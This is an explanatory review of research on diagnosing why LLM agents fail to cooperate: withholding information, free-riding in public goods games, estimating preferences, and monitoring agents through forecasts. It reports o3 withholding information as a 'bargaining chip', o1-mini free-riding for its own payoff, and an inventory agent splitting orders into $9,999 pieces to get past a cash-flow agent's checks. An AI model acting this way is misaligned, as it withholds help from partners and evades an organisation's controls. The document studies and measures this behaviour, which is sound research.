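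An agent that completes few tasks may be bad at asking for information, or its partners may be withholding it. To find out which, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software makes all the requests, the agents only have to reply and submit finished tasks, so they can't fail by forgetting to ask. When software sends all the replies, the agents only have to ask and submit, so none of them can withhold information.

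They also tried two remedies: an explicit protocol that told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit as soon as they could, and a bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent. The first three columns of figures below show tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total. The last two show the percentage change in tasks completed when the agents had the protocol or the bonus but no automation.

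| Model | No automation | Automated requests | Automated replies | Protocol | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | +82.6 | +190.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | +99.3 | +74.5 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | +25.3 | +19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | +78.0 | +46.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | +64.4 | +20.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | +20.6 | +9.6 |
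| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | +5.9 | −4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | +2.4 | +1.1 |

o3, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini did almost perfectly when software sent the replies and very badly when they had to reply themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three could do the work but withheld information. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, replying well but failing to ask for what it needed. DeepSeek-R1 had moderate trouble with both sides and GPT-4.1-mini had severe trouble with both. Stronger models were not reliably more helpful: across the eight, general capability had a correlation of only 0.16 with tasks completed.

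They use this division to explain the remedies. A protocol helps agents that don't know what to do by turning a vague goal into steps. A bonus gives agents that are indifferent to others a reason to send.

The figures support this account only in part. The bonus outperformed the protocol only for o3, and not for GPT-5-mini or o3-mini, which were supposed to be withholding. The protocol also tells agents to send what others request, so it could reduce withholding as well as confusion. And o3-mini completed far fewer tasks with automated requests than without them, although a model that merely withholds should do no worse when others ask for more. The number of requests may have distracted it. It submitted 61 per cent of its finished tasks, down from 95 per cent, so part of the decline was a failure to do its own work.

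Judging by the agents' private notes, o3 is the clearest case of deliberate withholding. It explicitly mentioned withholding or bargaining in 39.3 per cent of its notes, compared with 8.1 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 0.1 per cent for o3-mini. In one note, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip."

But o3 may have withheld information because of a belief about its partners. Withholding earned it nothing directly, so it would help only if the partners traded information for information, as copies of o3 perhaps did. Researchers could test this by pairing o3 with software that answers all its requests, while leaving o3 to decide whether to answer the software's requests. If o3 knew that its partners would always reply and still sent nothing, it could not be withholding information to bargain for theirs.

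This environment has no real conflict of interest, so it can't explain why agents defect in social dilemmas, where cooperating means giving something up. But it shows how automating part of a task can locate a failure. In a dilemma, researchers could similarly supply the prediction and let the agent choose the move, or let the agent predict and have code play the best response. Riemer and colleagues' imaginary player is an example of the second approach.

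### Did the free-riders expect others to contribute?

A public goods game does contain a conflict of interest. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play one for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two groups and gives up to 20 tokens to that group's pool, which is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among its members. In one of the groups, members can then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone gives all 20, and 40 if nobody gives any. The prompt gave the agents no goal.

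Models without built-in reasoning gave an average of 13.7 to 18.7 tokens a round, and reasoning models gave 5.4 to 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, gave the least, with 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions. None of the models without built-in reasoning ever gave so little. By contrast, o3-mini on its medium reasoning setting gave about 10 tokens almost regardless of what happened, which is closer to a fixed habit than to free-riding. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini's high setting come from one run each.

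Low contributions alone can't show whether an agent was pessimistic about the others. In a group of seven, each token given returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the giver. Even in a group of two, it returns only 0.8. Without punishments or rewards, a selfish agent therefore does best in any single round by giving nothing, whatever it expects the others to do. Its expectations matter only if its contribution might influence what the others do later.

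One o1-mini agent's written reasons suggest that it began free-riding deliberately. In the first round it joined the group with sanctions, gave 10 tokens and lost heavily because others punished it. In the second round it moved to the group without sanctions, noted that the others had been giving around 10 tokens, and gave nothing to "maximize my own payoff." It did not expect the others to give nothing, so pessimism about them can't have caused it to start free-riding. By round 10 it was justifying its choice by their minimal contributions, and by then many of its partners, also copies of o1-mini, were probably giving very little.

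In the first of those decisions, the agent did express one pessimistic belief, that the others were unlikely to give more without sanctions. It may therefore have thought that its own contributions would not lead them to give more. A selfish agent that expected generosity to spread might have contributed for a few rounds.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the reasons agents gave for their contribution decisions. Free-riding appeared in 28.3 per cent of the reasons from agents whose contributions declined over time, such as o1-mini, and in 0.1 per cent of those from agents that became more cooperative. This fits deliberate free-riding, but none of the 15 categories distinguishes agents that expected others to contribute from agents that didn't. Asking each agent to forecast the others' contributions before it chose would have made that distinction possible.

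The generous agents' motives are uncertain too. Llama 3.3 70B gave all 20 tokens in one round and wrote that this would increase the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff." In a group of seven, giving 20 tokens instead of none leaves the giver with 20 − 32/7, or about 15.4, fewer tokens. Llama could have gained only if rewards or later contributions from others more than covered that loss. It may have expected this, or it may have misunderstood the payoffs, in which case its generosity was partly a mistake.

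The finding that reasoning reduces cooperation may not extend to newer models. In de Melo and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, cooperated 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 42.9 per cent for the older GPT-4o, which doesn't reason by default. Affonso also found large differences between companies and between generations of models, so o1-mini is a poor guide to current models.

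### Estimating preferences and errors together

Researchers can look for the combination of preferences and errors that best explains many moves, rather than judging each move separately. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this for three open models in three social dilemmas. The prompt includes the partner's rule, so the agent doesn't have to infer it.

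A simplified version shows how the method works. Suppose an agent values an outcome at (1 − *a*) times its own points plus *a* times its partner's, so that *a* = 0 means pure selfishness. If cooperating is worth *g* more to the agent than defecting, the probability that it cooperates is

1 / (1 + e^(−*βg*)),

where *β* measures how reliably the agent picks the option it values more. At *β* = 0 it chooses at random.

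Suppose an agent plays a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma and knows that its partner will cooperate. Cooperating gives both players 8 points, and defecting gives the agent 10 and the partner 0, so *g* = 10*a* − 2. A selfish but careless agent with *a* = 0 and *β* = 0.2 cooperates 40 per cent of the time. So does a slightly generous and more careful agent with *a* = 0.16 and *β* = 1. An observer who sees only this game cannot distinguish them. But if the reward for defecting rises from 10 to 14 points, the careless agent cooperates 23 per cent of the time and the more careful one 2 per cent.

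Abels and colleagues therefore varied the payoffs, the number of rounds and the partner's rule across 500 scenarios in each dilemma. Their full model also covers concern about inequality and the environment, short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating moves, and random lapses. Preferences estimated from separate choice tasks, such as dividing money, did not consistently predict how the language models played, so these tasks are a poor substitute for observing play. Estimates from one dilemma did help predict play in the others.

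The method relies on the agent using what the prompt says about its partner. If an agent acts on its own guess instead of the stated rule, the estimates will wrongly attribute the resulting moves to its preferences or to carelessness.

### Betting on the next move

Most of these tests require a laboratory. For agents working inside an organisation, Reid and colleagues proposed in 2025 that each agent, before acting, should write a short forecast, or "bet", of every other agent's next action. A separate monitor compares the forecasts with what happens, and an agent that is often wrong probably has a poor model of its partners.

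In the retailer invented by Reid and colleagues, the inventory agent might forecast that the pricing agent will cut prices to increase demand, when it actually raises them by 250 per cent. The company could run the agents through many simulated surges and delays based on its past sales, and look for repeated errors of this kind before using the system. It would also test each agent alone, because an agent that does well alone but forecasts badly in the group is likely to be making wrong assumptions about the others. Reid and colleagues report no trial of this proposal.

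Forecasts stated as probabilities would be easier to score than sentences. The monitor could penalise each forecast by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a partner cooperates half the time, an agent that always gives cooperation a 90 per cent chance has an average penalty of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for an agent that always gives it 50 per cent. An agent minimises its expected penalty by stating the probability it believes.

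Bets can reveal that an agent has a poor model of its partner, but they can't reveal whether it has bad intentions. The inventory agent that split its orders into $9,999 pieces would probably have won its bets, since it understood exactly how the cash-flow agent would react. When an agent bets accurately but still makes harmful moves, that is a reason to examine its goals and planning.

An agent that keeps defecting against tit for tat can also win its bets that the partner will defect, because its own moves make the partner defect. Monitoring would reveal more if the agent also had to predict what the partner would do after a cooperative move, and occasionally had to make that move to test the prediction.

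### When the tests mislead

An agent's stated belief may not be the one that guides its move. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model played rock-paper-scissors much better than its predictions implied, so comparing its moves with those predictions would have led to a wrong diagnosis. An agent's written reasons may not have guided its move either, and de Melo and colleagues warn that models may produce them after the fact. Asking for a forecast can also change the move, as it did when GPT-4 began to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes. A monitor could avoid this by asking a separate copy of the agent with the same record, but that copy's answer is even further removed from the decision.

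Correcting an agent's belief can also change its goal. Telling an agent that its partner wants to cooperate may sound like a request to be nice. GPT-4 became more forgiving when its prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, but it could have taken that sentence either as information or as a hint to forgive. *Exploit or conform?* (2026) deals with this problem by stating the agent's goals in the prompt, such as earning money or conforming to the community, and separately varying what the community believes. Another check is to give the agent equally friendly information that should make no difference to a selfish player. If the agent still becomes more cooperative, the tone of the prompt is probably responsible.

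An agent can also have both faults. Suppose a selfish agent wrongly believes that its tit-for-tat partner always defects, and the chance of another round is only 20 per cent. Correcting the belief alone doesn't make the agent cooperate, because the game is likely to end too soon for cooperation to be worthwhile, whatever the agent believes about its partner. Raising the chance to 90 per cent alone doesn't work either, because the agent still expects constant defection. The agent cooperates only when the researcher makes both changes. A researcher who tried only the first would call the agent selfish, and one who tried only the second might conclude that it ignores incentives.
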